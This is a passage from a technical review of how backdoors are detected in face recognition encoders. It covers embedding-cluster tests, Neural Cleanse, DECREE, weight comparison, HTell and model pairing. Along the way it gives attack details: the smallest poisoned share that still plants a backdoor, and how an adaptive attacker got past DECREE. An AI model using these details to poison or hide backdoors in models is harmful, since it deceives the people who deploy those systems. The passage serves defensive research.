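1. From a small set of images known to be clean, estimate S, the covariance matrix of the variation. It records how widely one person's embeddings normally spread in each direction.
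2. For each label in the training set, fit a single group with one centre **μ**.
3. Fit two groups to the same label, with centres **μ**₁ and **μ**₂ and the same S. Start with a random split, compute the centres, move each image to the group it fits better, and repeat until the groups stop changing.
4. Measure how much better two groups fit than one.
5. Flag the label if this improvement is far from the median for all labels. The cutoff is 7.4 times the typical deviation.

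The measure in step 4 is

J = Σ [ (**r** − **μ**)ᵀ S⁻¹ (**r** − **μ**) − (**r** − **μ**ⱼ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (**r** − **μ**ⱼ) ]

where **μ**ⱼ is the centre of the group that the image belongs to. Each bracket is the squared distance to the single centre minus the squared distance to the nearer of two. The S⁻¹ divides distances by the normal variation in that direction, so differences that are common among clean photographs count for little.

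In the example with the childhood photographs, if the centres are plain averages and S is left out, separating the childhood photographs F and G from the other images reduces the total squared distance by 31.5. Separating the poisoned images P and Q reduces it by only 25.7, so the childhood photographs look more suspicious. If the clean images have a variance of 1 in the first number and, because everyone ages, 9 in the second, then including S changes the reductions to 3.5 for F and G and 23.4 for P and Q, and the test picks out the poisoned pair.

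Tang and colleagues observed that MegaFace identities with both baby and adult photographs scored higher than other clean identities. With each of four triggers, the poisoned identities scored higher still, orders of magnitude above clean ones.

They compared the test with activation clustering on 1,376 backdoored traffic-sign models and 320 backdoored CIFAR-10 models for each kind of backdoor. The table gives the share of clean labels that each method flagged at a 5% miss rate.

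| Dataset | Images on which the trigger works | Activation clustering | Identity plus variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | Any class | 0% | 0% |
| Traffic signs | One class only | 77.5% | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | Any class | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | One class only | 21.1% | 0% |

A trigger that works on only one source class is the counterpart of a one-to-one backdoor. The network must recognise both the source class and the trigger, so the trigger no longer dominates the embedding, and the clean and poisoned images overlap. This overlap makes activation clustering almost useless on traffic signs.

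The new test needs a small set of clean images. Tang and colleagues normally used 10% of the dataset but found that 0.3% could be enough. The test still worked when up to 17% of the supposedly clean images in each class were poisoned.

### Many people with few photographs

Even a false alarm rate of 0.15% would mean checking about 970 innocent identities in a dataset with as many people as MegaFace. The number could well be higher, since the traffic-sign dataset has about 900 images per class, which gives much steadier estimates than six images per person.

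Activation clustering, as published, doesn't run on six images. After centring, six points span at most five dimensions, so the method can't extract 10 components from them. The relative size of the clusters also means little. The most even split of six photographs after three and three is four and two, which puts 33% of them in the smaller cluster. That is close to the most uneven split that Chen and colleagues saw in a clean label.

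Chen and colleagues suggest that an inspector view a mosaic of each cluster's images and their average. This should work well for patch triggers on faces. Alignment puts the eyes in the same place in every crop, so averaging many different people produces a blurred face, but a sticker that is always in the same corner stays sharp.

### How many poisoned images an attack needs

Le Roux and colleagues measured how far they could reduce the share of poisoned images before an all-to-one backdoor stopped working. They trained MobileFaceNet in batches of 1,024 images, using relabelled images and the small patch. The ranges cover seven test collections.

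| Poisoned share of the training set | Poisoned images per batch, on average | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 51 | 100% |
| 0.01 | 10 | 100% |
| 0.005 | 5 | 99.9–100% |
| 0.001 | 1 | 96.1–99.3% |
| 0.0005 | 0.5 | 99.5–100% |
| 0.0001 | 0.1 | 0.4–4.2% |

One poisoned image in 2,000 is therefore enough to implant the backdoor, but one in 10,000 isn't. Le Roux and colleagues attribute the failure at the lower rate to long runs of batches without a poisoned image. The encoder updates its weights after every batch, and too many updates without a poisoned image erase what it learned from the last one.

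This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't show exactly at what share forgetting begins. At a share of 0.0005, about 60% of batches contained no poisoned image, and the attack still worked almost perfectly. At 0.0001, about 90% of batches contained none. If the explanation is right, the limit also depends on the batch size, so a company that trains with larger batches can't assume the same limit.

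Poisoned images can make up most of one label even when they are a small share of the training set. In a dataset the size of MegaFace, 0.05% is about 2,000 images. An all-to-one attack gives them all the same label, and the real person with that label might have only six photographs. Chen and colleagues treat the smaller cluster as poisoned, and Tran and colleagues assume that less than half of a label's images are poisoned. Both methods would flag the six genuine photographs here, because the smaller group is always farther from the average. An inspector should therefore look at both groups before deleting either.

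Counting the images per label would find such an attack sooner. In their MegaFace experiment, Tang and colleagues added poisoned images amounting to 2% of the training set, or about 80,000 images. If these all had the same label, a count would have been enough to find the attack without a statistical test.

Le Roux and colleagues therefore recommend large datasets with many identities and a limit on images per person. With 4 million images and at most 200 per person, one label can make up no more than 0.00005 of the training set, half the share at which the attack failed. The limit offers less protection in small datasets because a share of 0.0005 in a set of 50,000 images is only 25 images, and many genuine people have that many.

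### Early Identity Pruning

Le Roux and colleagues also noticed that an encoder trained from scratch usually learns to match triggered faces sooner than ordinary ones, presumably because a fixed pattern is easier to recognise than a face. Their defence, Early Identity Pruning, removes the identities that the encoder learns fastest. During training, the program records how often the encoder assigns each person's images to the right identity. After 500 batches it deletes the identity with the highest accuracy from the training set and resets the counts. It does this again every 500 batches until it has deleted ten. (The published pseudocode selects the lowest accuracy, but the accompanying text and the comment in the code say the best-predicted identity, so this is probably a misprint.)

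The group tested the defence on the same five encoder architectures as before. The attack success rate was zero on all five after batch 3,000, so the poisoned identity was presumably among the first six the program deleted. The finished encoders were about as accurate as clean ones trained normally.

Nine of the ten deleted identities were not poisoned. Removing those nine from many thousands hardly affects the encoder, but the program deletes ten identities from any training set, poisoned or not. The deletion can therefore remove a backdoor without showing whether there was one. A company that wants to know whether someone attacked it still has to look through the photographs of those ten people, which takes minutes instead of months.

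The defence may also depend on the number of poisoned images. When Le Roux and colleagues attacked encoders with relabelled images, they normally used a poisoned share of 0.05, so the poisoned identity appeared about 51 times per batch. A typical person in a dataset like MegaFace would appear less than once in 500 batches. The encoder might learn the poisoned identity early partly because it appears so much more often. If so, the defence would be slower to find an attack with a share of 0.0005, which is still enough to plant a backdoor.

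The program may also wrongly delete people who rarely appear. If someone appears once and the encoder happens to identify them correctly, their accuracy is 100%. Requiring a minimum number of appearances before an identity can qualify would be a simple fix.

### When the poisoned images have correct labels

In a clean-label attack, the poisoned pictures show the person named on the label, so there is no other person whose embeddings theirs could resemble. That person's clean and poisoned pictures differ only in the trigger, which the encoder has little need to rely on.

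*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested spectral signatures on poisoned images of this kind, though not on faces. The target class had 800 images, 100 of them poisoned, and the method flagged about 135. A random selection of 135 would have included about 17 poisoned images. Spectral signatures found none for most pairs of classes and almost half for one pair. The experimenters had made the task easier by specifying which class was poisoned.

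Even with relabelled images, a very faint trigger can leave the groups poorly separated. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) gives the example of a single altered pixel on CIFAR-10. For clean-label attacks, the survey describes a defence that compares each image with its nearest neighbours in the network's feature space. This can help when a poisoned image lies among images of another class. It is less promising for a photograph of the victim with a sticker added, because the nearest neighbours are probably other photographs of the victim.

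Although clean-label attacks on encoders often failed in the earlier results, the mask-like pattern always worked, so an inspector can't ignore them.

### Detectors that rely less on separation

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues that every detector has to assume something about the data or the attack, because otherwise nothing distinguishes a poisoned image from an unusual clean one. One common assumption is that the embeddings of poisoned and clean images form separate groups. In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) confirmed that this holds under many standard attacks, but showed that an attacker can make it fail, as other work since 2019 had suggested. They classify Tang and colleagues' test as relying on this assumption, although it tolerates more overlap between the groups than activation clustering does.

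One response is to make a weak trace easier to detect, which *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (Yang, Miller and Kesidis, 2025) does for tests of the finished model. Several of these tests search for an input that makes the model as confident as possible in a given class, then flag any class with unusually high confidence. A weak backdoor may not stand out, because a clean class with very distinctive features can score just as high.

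Yang and colleagues first learn each class's normal features from a few clean images, then penalise the search for using them. The search then has little left to use in a clean class, but it can still use the trigger in a poisoned one. For a simplified linear classifier, they show that every clean class's score drops to zero while the poisoned class's score stays positive.

The change improved several existing detectors on CIFAR-10, traffic signs and everyday pictures. The attacks included one that mixes relabelled and correctly labelled images. A company that has kept its encoder's reference directions could use them as the output classes the method needs, but would have to search separately for each person in the training set.

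*From Detection to Correction* (Wahida, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) presents TrueBiometric, a system that checks training images without using the encoder's embeddings. It gives each image to five vision-language models, which can interpret pictures and describe them in words. If a majority detect a trigger, the system flags the image and adds calculated noise to cancel the trigger, so the company can keep the picture. The inspector needs neither clean images nor any knowledge of the trigger. The group designed the system particularly for clean-label attacks, in which poisoned images have correct labels. Those labels don't prevent detection because the models examine the picture itself. On three benchmark datasets, the system detected and corrected 100% of the poisoned images without reducing accuracy on clean ones.

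This method replaces latent separability with the assumption that a trigger looks out of place. That is reasonable for a sticker on a cheek but less so for ordinary glasses, since models that flagged glasses would flag everyone who wears them. The vote also helps only if the five models make different mistakes. Suppose each wrongly flags 10% of clean images. If their errors are independent, a majority will be wrong about 0.9% of the time, or roughly 34,000 false alarms in a dataset of 4 million images. If all five make the same mistakes, there will be 400,000.

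## Testing a delivered encoder without its training data

A customer who has only an encoder's weights and some clean photographs has no example of the trigger, so the usual approach is to search for one. A program adds a random pattern to clean faces and adjusts it step by step until the model gives wrong results. Some such pattern exists for every model, backdoored or not, so only a small one is evidence of a backdoor.

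### Neural Cleanse

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) introduced the search that later work uses as its standard comparison. The search is for classifiers, and it relies on the fact that an all-to-one backdoor lets a small change make any face be classified as the victim. If a 25-pixel square has this effect, the smallest pattern that does so can't be larger than 25 pixels. Making the model classify every face as some other person on its list should take a much larger change.

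The program tests one identity, t, at a time. It combines each clean face x with a mask m and a pattern p, by the same formula that describes poisoned images, to get an altered face x′. It then looks for the mask and pattern that minimise

loss(t, f(x′)) + λ‖m‖₁

Here f(x′) is the classifier's output, and the loss is high when it is not t. The term ‖m‖₁ is the sum of the mask values, so a solid square of 5 by 5 pixels has size 25. Without this term, the program could paste a photograph of t over the whole image. λ sets how heavily size counts, and the program keeps adjusting it so that the pattern still turns more than 99% of the clean images into t.

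Once the program has a pattern for every identity, it compares their sizes. It finds the median size, measures how far each size lies from the median, and takes the median of those distances, known as the MAD (median absolute deviation). Then

anomaly index = |size − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

The constant makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation if the sizes follow a bell curve. Wang and colleagues flagged an identity if its pattern was unusually small and its index was above 2.

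Suppose five identities need patterns of sizes 100, 110, 90, 105 and 25. The median is 100, the distances from it are 0, 10, 10, 5 and 75, and the MAD is 10. The last identity has an index of 75 / 14.8 = 5.1, so the program flags it. The identity with a pattern of size 90 has an index of only 0.7.

The group tried this on four backdoored face classifiers. Two had learned their triggers from poisoned images, and the other two came from an earlier attack that retuned particular neurons in VGG-Face, a public face model.

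| Face classifier | Identities | Size of the attacker's trigger | Size of the pattern found | Clean identities flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube Face | 1,283 | 25 | 23 | 23 |
| PubFig | 65 | 576 | 171 | 0 |
| VGG-Face, square trigger | 2,622 | 3,481 | 311 | 1 |
| VGG-Face, watermark trigger | 2,622 | 3,598 | 574 | 0 |

The search flagged the true victim in all four. Every backdoored model had an index above 3, and none of the matching clean models had an index above 2.

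The patterns it found did not always resemble the attacker's trigger. In the first two models, they appeared in the same place as the trigger, slightly altered or with pixels missing. In the VGG-Face models, they looked different, appeared elsewhere in the image and were less than a sixth of the trigger's size. An inspector therefore can't assume that a pattern found this way shows what the attacker will use. The difference also matters for blocking attacks. Wang and colleagues built a filter that rejects images that activate the same neurons as the pattern found. At a 5% false alarm rate, it missed less than 2% of triggered images on the models with poisoned training data, but 4.3% and 28.5% on the two VGG-Face models.

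Large triggers are harder to find because they stand out less from the patterns that clean identities need. On a traffic-sign classifier, the method failed once the square covered more than about a fifth of the image. On YouTube Face, it still worked when the trigger covered 39% of the image, because each clean identity needs a larger pattern when there are more identities to tell apart. The outlier score also relies on most identities being clean. In the YouTube Face model, it could handle separate backdoors for up to 375 people, or 29% of the identities. When several triggers lead to the same victim, one run finds only one of them.

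More fundamentally, the search looks only for a fixed pattern in a fixed place. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022) point out in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* that such searches fail when the trigger is a change of style across the image. The search would probably also fail when the trigger is a smile, since no single pattern of pixels can add a smile to every face.

### One search per identity, or one per pair

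On YouTube Face, each search took 14.6 seconds on a single graphics card, so testing all 1,283 identities took 5.2 hours. Wang and colleagues cut this to 1.3 hours by stopping every search early, then finishing only the 100 most suspicious and another 100 chosen at random to estimate the normal range. The shorter version still found the victim, and it flagged nine clean identities instead of 23.

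A one-to-one backdoor takes much longer to search for. The search normally requires a pattern to work on nearly everyone, but a one-to-one trigger works on only one impostor. The program therefore has to run a separate search for each possible pair of impostor and victim, using only that impostor's photographs. The next table shows how long this would take at 14.6 seconds per search. The second row has as many identities as CASIA-WebFace, the dataset on which Unnervik and Marcel trained FaceNet, and the third has as many as MegaFace.

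| Identities | One search per identity | One search per pair |
|---|---|---|
| 1,283 | 5.2 hours | 278 days |
| 10,575 | 43 hours | 52 years |
| 647,608 | 109 days | 194,000 years |

Newer hardware and many machines in parallel would shorten all of these times, but not enough to make the last column practical for a large collection. Wang and colleagues suggest that a divide-and-conquer scheme could multiply the computation by only log N instead of N, where N is the number of identities. They left this scheme for future work and tested the pairwise search only on a classifier of handwritten digits, which has 90 pairs.

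### When there are no identities to search

A delivered encoder has no list of identities, so Neural Cleanse has no target identity t to use in its loss. An inspector could try to supply one by collecting photographs of volunteers and training a small classifier on their embeddings, then run Neural Cleanse on the classifier.

Feng, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders*, tested this idea on an encoder for everyday pictures. The attacker had chosen a photograph of the digit one as the target. When the classifier built on the encoder covered digits, Neural Cleanse gave an anomaly index of 2.18 and detected the backdoor. It missed the backdoor in the same encoder when the classifier covered animals and vehicles (1.23) or traffic signs (1.49). Detection looks even harder with faces, because the reserved region of an all-to-one backdoor corresponds to no one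 until the accomplice enrols, so none of the inspector's volunteers is likely to be in it.

Feng and colleagues' own method, DECREE, needs no target. It relies on a backdoored encoder giving triggered images almost the same embedding, whatever else they show. In one of their backdoored encoders, the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of random pictures was 0.24 without the trigger and 0.99 with it. In a clean encoder, the same trigger raised the similarity only from 0.22 to 0.29.

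DECREE therefore looks for the smallest mask that makes the embeddings coincide:

minimise ‖m‖₁ subject to average cos(E(x′ᵢ), E(x′ⱼ)) > 0.99

Here E is the encoder, and x′ᵢ and x′ⱼ are two different pictures with the same pattern added. The search can always succeed, because a pattern that covers the whole picture makes all pictures identical. DECREE therefore measures how much of the picture the pattern has to cover. It divides the mask's size by the largest possible size and flags the encoder if the result is below 0.1.

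Feng and colleagues tested DECREE on 444 encoders, none of them for faces. It caught 330 of the 333 backdoored encoders and wrongly flagged 2 of the 111 clean ones. Each test took 15 to 20 seconds because DECREE runs only one search per encoder, regardless of how many people the encoder was trained on. The inspector doesn't need the training images. DECREE still separated clean from backdoored encoders when the search used images from a different dataset.

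The 15-pixel square that Le Roux and colleagues planted in face encoders covers 1.8% of the crop, well under DECREE's limit. Their sine wave covers the whole crop at a strength of 0.3, so its mask has a size of 0.3, three times the limit. The search might still find a smaller pattern that activates the same backdoor, but an inspector can't count on it. Feng and colleagues found that DECREE may fail on triggers spread over the whole image. DECREE also relies on triggered embeddings being almost identical. When an attacker who knew the test trained an encoder to weaken this similarity, the score rose to 0.14 and the encoder passed, although the attack success rate fell from 99.9% to 69.9%.

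Both cut-offs would need checking before use on faces. A face recognition system accepts two photographs of one person at a similarity well below 0.99, so a backdoor may work without making the embeddings of triggered faces that similar. The limit of 0.1 comes from encoders that distinguish objects, so the normal size for face encoders would have to be measured on a set of clean ones.

DECREE can't detect one-to-one backdoors, because their trigger has no effect on photographs of the inspector's volunteers. Its search would need photographs of the impostor, who is one of perhaps thousands of people in a training set that the inspector doesn't have.

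### Searching among things people wear

A search that can change any pixel tends to produce coloured specks that nobody could wear. Raj and colleagues therefore add a second stage to look for a real object that resembles the specks.

The first stage is close to Neural Cleanse, with an extra penalty on sharp edges, which makes the pattern smoother and easier to recognise. It needs 200 clean photographs. The second stage uses pictures of sunglasses, hats, bow ties, masks and false moustaches. For each object, a program finds the position and size at which it best matches the pattern, pastes the object onto clean faces at that position and size, and counts how many of those faces the network identifies as the victim. The object with the most such misidentifications comes first in the list.

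The group trained 50 backdoored classifiers of an older design, DeepID, on YouTube faces, each with a different accessory as its trigger. The inspector's collection also had 50 accessories, similar to the attacker's but not identical, so it might contain a different model of red sunglasses. An identification counted as correct if an object of the right type and colour was among the top five. The group compared the method with a brute-force search, which skips the first stage and pastes every object at many positions and sizes.

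| | Two-stage search | Brute force |
|---|---|---|
| Right type and colour in the top five | 74% | 56% |
| The same, with 101 irrelevant objects added to the collection | 68% | 38% |
| Best object fools the network on over 80% of faces | 92% | 82% |
| Two objects needed at once, both identified | 20% | 0% |

The gap in the first row is nine networks out of 50, and part of it could be due to chance. This suggests that most of the success comes from having a good collection. An inspector can often find a hat trigger by brute force if the collection includes the right kind of hat, but neither method can identify a trigger unlike anything in the collection. The first stage helps more as the collection grows. It also helps when the trigger is a combination, such as a red hat and a blue bow tie, because brute force then has to try pairs of objects.

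Both searches do better in the third row than in the first because networks often respond to objects that resemble the trigger. Finding a similar hat that also opens the door is as informative as finding the trigger itself for someone deciding whether to install the network.

These identification results start from a network known to be compromised and a known victim. When Raj and colleagues had to decide whether a network was backdoored at all, they searched every identity and flagged the network if any object fooled it on more than 80% of faces. On ten backdoored and ten clean networks, this gave a miss rate of 6% and a false alarm rate of 50%. (Ten networks can't produce a miss rate of 6% in a single run, so this is presumably an average over several.)

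The brute-force half would be easy to adapt to an encoder, though Raj and colleagues tested only classifiers. An inspector could paste the same glasses on photographs of many different people and count how many pairs the encoder then matches. This requires no identities and no access to the weights. However, pasted glasses only roughly approximate glasses worn on a real face under real light.

### Comparing the weights with those of clean models

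The test by Unnervik and Marcel measures how much clean models differ from one another, then checks whether the suspect model differs from them by more than that. Even two training runs on the same data never end with exactly the same weights, because chance affects details such as the order of the images. The test does not search for a trigger.

It examines a single layer, the one that produces FaceNet's embedding. Unnervik had earlier fine-tuned two other face networks on poisoned images and found that the weights changed mostly near the output, which makes a late layer a sensible place to look. The layer has 512 × 1,792 weights, and the test treats them as 1,792 vectors of 512 numbers:

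1. Collect these vectors from 18 clean networks.
2. Compress each vector to 76 numbers, which keeps 95% of the variation.
3. Fit a Gaussian mixture, a sum of bell-shaped clouds that describes where the vectors of clean networks usually lie. The best fit used 1,792 clouds, as many as there are vectors in one layer.
4. Compute how probable the suspect network's vectors are under this mixture, and multiply the probabilities together. A low result means that the network is unusual.

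This test separated all 22 backdoored networks from the 12 clean ones. The backdoors were one-to-one, with randomly chosen impostors and victims and a range of triggers, including a small white square, a flower and an eyebrow. The inspector made no assumptions about the trigger. A pairwise trigger search would have taken years.

But the conditions favoured the test. Every network, clean or backdoored, started from the same published weights, and the group trained only the last layers, including the one that the test examines. The clean networks therefore stayed similar to one another, and the inspector knew which layers had been trained. A real supplier may have trained every layer from a different starting point, with unpublished settings. Unnervik suggests repeating the training with varied settings to cover these unknowns, and testing several layers. This takes more computation and widens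 the normal range, within which a backdoored network could go undetected.

The descriptions of some published models name a public training set, which an inspector can use to train clean reference models. This works only if the public set is free of the poisoned images. Otherwise, the reference models will learn the same backdoor and the suspect model will look normal. An inspector who can't produce comparable models can still use model pairing, which needs only one other encoder.

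### Tests that need a classification layer

Three other tests have high reported detection rates on classifiers of digits, clothes, traffic signs or everyday pictures. They were not tried on faces and do not work on a bare encoder.

*AEGIS* (Soremekun, Udeshi and Chattopadhyay, 2020) looks for backdoors in models that have had adversarial training, which teaches a model to classify images correctly even when they have been altered to fool it. This training also makes the model able to generate images. If a program changes random noise to raise the score for "dog", something like a dog appears. AEGIS generates images this way for every class and groups them by their features inside the model. The target class of a backdoor should produce extra groups, because the model associates that class with both the trigger and its usual appearance. Activation clustering uses the same idea but needs the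 poisoned images.

Soremekun and colleagues report that AEGIS detected 91.6% of backdoored models without flagging a clean one. When it also had to identify the target class, its false alarm rate was 11.1%. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) notes that the method doesn't apply to models with standard training and has difficulty with triggers blended over the whole image. AEGIS therefore doesn't apply to an encoder given standard training with a large-margin loss, even if the supplier provides the reference directions.

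Yang and colleagues' class subspace orthogonalization, which penalises a search for using a class's normal features, gave its best results with a maximum-margin test. That test searches for an input that makes the model score one class as far above all the others as possible. The group made the backdoors hard to detect by using as few poisoned images as would still work. For a one-to-one patch trigger on CIFAR-10, the penalty raised detection from 66% to 96%. When the attacker had also put the trigger on correctly labelled images of other classes, to keep it from working on those classes, the penalty raised detection from 40% to 70%.

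The improved test was still weak against some one-to-one backdoors. With the same share of poisoned images and a trigger that slightly warps the image, the test detected 88% of all-to-one backdoors but only 20% of one-to-one backdoors.

*Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) introduces HTell, a test that uses no images. It feeds random vectors into the classifier's head, the last part of the model, which turns an embedding into a score for each class, and records which classes are predicted. A clean head should assign these vectors fairly evenly across the classes. A backdoor tends to enlarge the region of embedding space that belongs to the target class, so many more of the random vectors fall there.

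On 4,850 backdoored and 426 clean models, HTell had a miss rate of about 1% and a false alarm rate of 2.1%, and it took 13 milliseconds per model. On a smaller set of the same kind, Neural Cleanse detected between 53% and 100% of the backdoored models, depending on the dataset. (The paper gives 47% as the overall figure, which is lower than the result for any of the four datasets. Weighting those results by the number of models gives about 56%.)

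HTell first needs calibration, for which Yu and colleagues trained 85 clean and 485 backdoored models. It also assumes that planting the backdoor changed the head. On models where only the layers before the head had changed, it detected 11% of backdoors on CIFAR-10 and 5% on traffic signs. Feeding in the random vectors one block earlier raised these rates to 92% and 89%.

In face recognition, the head consists of the discarded reference directions. A customer could ask the supplier for them and then run a test that takes milliseconds. But a dishonest supplier could send directions from another training run, so the customer should first check that the directions classify photographs of the training identities correctly. Yu and colleagues also tested backdoored encoders by training new classifiers on top of them, and caught 119 of 120. For faces, the new classifier would presumably have to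 include the attacker's target, which was also an obstacle to using Neural Cleanse.

### Patterns that sway clean models

Clean models respond to small patterns too, because a model can recognize a class with very distinctive features from only a hint of them. If one person wears red-framed glasses in every training photograph of them, the network may well learn that red frames are good evidence for that person. A search for triggers will then return a small pair of red frames, which looks just like a natural trigger even though nobody planted it. Raj and colleagues attribute their false alarm rate of 50% to accidental backdoors of this kind.

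Yang and colleagues measured how common the problem is on ordinary image classifiers. The table gives the share of test runs in which each method flagged a clean model.

| Test | CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | Traffic signs (43 classes) | TinyImageNet (40 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 28% | 38% | 90% |
| Neural Cleanse, normal features penalised | 30% | 26% | 72% |
| Maximum margin | 14% | 24% | 22% |
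| Maximum margin, normal features penalised | 4% | 14% | 12% |

Each figure comes from ten models tested five times, so the exact values are uncertain. The penalty helps in most cases, which is consistent with distinctive classes causing the false alarms.

Long lists of identities are a second cause of false alarms. If pattern sizes followed a bell curve, about 2.3% would fall below Neural Cleanse's cut-off of two standard deviations below the middle. It would then flag about 29 of 1,283 clean identities by chance, which is not far from the 23 that it wrongly flagged in the backdoored YouTube Face model. A clean model with ten classes would have about a 21% chance of at least one false alarm, and a model with 1,283 would be almost certain to have one. The clean YouTube Face model had none, so real sizes evidently don't follow a bell curve closely. Still, an inspector of a large face model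 should give more weight to the gap between the smallest pattern and the next smallest than to whether the smallest falls below a fixed cut-off.

Wang and colleagues don't consider these false alarms a serious problem. An identity that a small pattern can imitate is easy to impersonate, whether or not anyone intended it, and the owner would want to know. They also retrained their models to ignore the patterns found, which reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point when done for the wrongly flagged identities. That is reasonable for an owner who wants a safer model, but it doesn't help a customer decide whether to accuse a supplier.

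To decide whether a pattern reveals a backdoor, the customer needs clean encoders for comparison. If the pattern is an object such as a hat, the customer can try it on a clean encoder directly. That test is misleading for a pattern from a pixel search, because the search tunes the pixels to one encoder and they often have little effect on another, even if both are clean. The customer should instead repeat the whole search on each clean encoder and compare the sizes of the patterns.

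## Comparing two encoders on the same face

Unnervik and colleagues' method, model pairing, raises an alarm when two encoders from different sources disagree about a face at the camera. It detects a backdoor when an attacker presents the trigger, without searching for the trigger beforehand.

Unnervik turned to this approach after comparing weights with those of clean models proved hard to extend. When Unnervik let training change more than the last layers, the most informative layer gave an AUC of 0.78 and the others between 0.45 and 0.63. AUC is the chance that a test ranks a random backdoored network as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

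### Translating one embedding into the other's space

Two encoders that both recognise a face perfectly well will still give it unrelated embeddings, because each training run arrives at its own arrangement of directions. Model pairing therefore needs a translator, which is a single linear layer:

**t** = W**p** + **c**

Here **p** is the embedding from one encoder, called the probe, W is a matrix, **c** is a constant vector, and **t** is the translated embedding. The other encoder, called the reference, gives the same image an embedding **r**, and the pair's score is the cosine similarity of **t** and **r**. Either encoder can take either role. The procedure has four steps:

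1. Run a collection of ordinary faces through both encoders. The faces need no names.
2. Adjust W and **c** to minimise the loss −cos(**t**, **r**), so that the two embeddings of each image point the same way.
3. Score some further ordinary faces and choose a threshold that a small share of them, such as 1%, falls below.
4. In use, score each arriving face and flag it if the score is below the threshold.

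Suppose embeddings have two numbers, **c** is zero, and W turns every vector by 90 degrees, so that (x, y) becomes (−y, x). The probe gives a man's face the embedding (0.6, 0.8), which translates to (−0.8, 0.6). The reference gives the same face (−0.6, 0.8), and the score is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. Now he puts on a sticker that activates a backdoor in the probe. The probe's embedding changes to (0.8, −0.6), which translates to (0.6, 0.8). The reference's embedding hardly changes, so the score falls to −0.36 + 0.64 = 0.28.

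Unnervik and colleagues fitted the translator on FFHQ, a set of about 70,000 unlabelled portraits from Flickr that neither encoder was trained on. The fit was best after around 100 batches of 128 images, or roughly 13,000 faces, and took seconds on one consumer graphics card. That many faces is enough because the layer is small. With embeddings of 512 numbers, each output depends on 512 weights and one constant, so 13,000 faces provide about 25 examples for each number to be fitted.

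It is less obvious why a linear map should work at all, since each encoder is a highly non-linear function of the image. The reason lies in the last step of training, which is linear. In a simplified classifier, a person's score is the product of the embedding and that person's reference direction. If the rows of a matrix A are the reference directions, an embedding **a** produces the scores A**a**. Suppose a second network, with directions B and embeddings **b**, learns to give every image the same scores. Then A**a** = B**b**, and provided that B's directions span the whole space,

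**b** = (BᵀB)⁻¹BᵀA**a**

which is a linear map from one embedding to the other. Real networks give only roughly equal scores, and encoders trained on different people have no scores in common, so for face encoders this is a motivation and not a proof. The direct evidence is experimental. Unnervik and colleagues cite work by McNeely-White and others from 2022, which found that a linear map plus a constant turns one face model's embeddings into good approximations of another's.

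### Results with one or two backdoored encoders

The experiments used two encoders. One was an off-the-shelf InsightFace model, apparently trained on 42 million pictures of 600,000 people. The other was FaceNet, which the group trained on CASIA-WebFace with or without a one-to-one backdoor. The two triggers were a large checkerboard on the cheek and a small white square around a single black pixel in the middle of the face.

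The group kept a backdoored FaceNet only if it scored at least 80% on four measures: overall accuracy, attack success rate, and recognition of the impostor and of the victim without the trigger. That left 23 networks with the checkerboard and 6 with the small square. The table shows the share of triggered images that the pair failed to flag (the miss rate) at thresholds that flag 0.1%, 1% or 5% of ordinary FFHQ faces. "(B)" marks a backdoored encoder.

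| Reference | Probe | Checkerboard, 0.1% | 1% | 5% | Small square, 0.1% | 1% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InsightFace | FaceNet (B) | 91.25% | 49.30% | 12.78% | 77.17% | 32.38% | 6.55% |
| FaceNet (B) | InsightFace | 75.60% | 36.63% | 1.93% | 80.03% | 33.16% | 4.88% |
| FaceNet | FaceNet (B) | 43.31% | 1.54% | 0.00% | 36.96% | 13.21% | 4.43% |
| FaceNet (B) | FaceNet | 14.48% | 0.56% | 0.00% | 47.40% | 11.10% | 4.22% |
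| FaceNet (B) | FaceNet (B) | 76.53% | 31.17% | 1.99% | 42.88% | 12.24% | 3.61% |

The first row shows the hardest case for the checkerboard. The pair missed nine in ten triggered images at the strictest threshold, half at the middle one and one in eight at the most lenient. The average miss rate over all ten combinations was 22.1% at the 1% setting.

Comparing the suspect FaceNet with a clean FaceNet worked much better than comparing it with InsightFace, especially for the checkerboard trigger. The two FaceNets had the same architecture and training data, so their embeddings of ordinary faces probably differ less, which makes a smaller displacement noticeable. Few customers could benefit from this, because they would need a clean encoder trained on the same people as the suspect one.

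### The same patches on a clean pair

Unnervik and colleagues also ran the triggered images through pairs of clean encoders, which have no backdoor. These pairs flagged none of the images at the 0.1% setting. The next table gives the share of triggered images that clean and backdoored pairs flagged at the other two settings. For backdoored pairs, this share is 100% minus the miss rate.

| Trigger | Reference and probe | Clean pair, 1% | FaceNet backdoored, 1% | Clean pair, 5% | FaceNet backdoored, 5% |
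|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard | InsightFace, FaceNet | 2.01% | 50.70% | 26.85% | 87.22% |
| Checkerboard | FaceNet, InsightFace | 4.17% | 63.37% | 31.10% | 98.07% |
| Small square | InsightFace, FaceNet | 0.00% | 67.62% | 13.33% | 93.45% |
| Small square | FaceNet, InsightFace | 1.67% | 66.84% | 29.17% | 95.12% |

At the 5% setting, a clean pair flagged 26.85% of the checkerboard images in the first row, over five times the rate for ordinary faces. The backdoor therefore can't account for all of the 87.22% that the backdoored pair flagged. If any pair would flag the images that a clean pair flags, the backdoor accounts for about 60 percentage points and something else accounts for the other 27.

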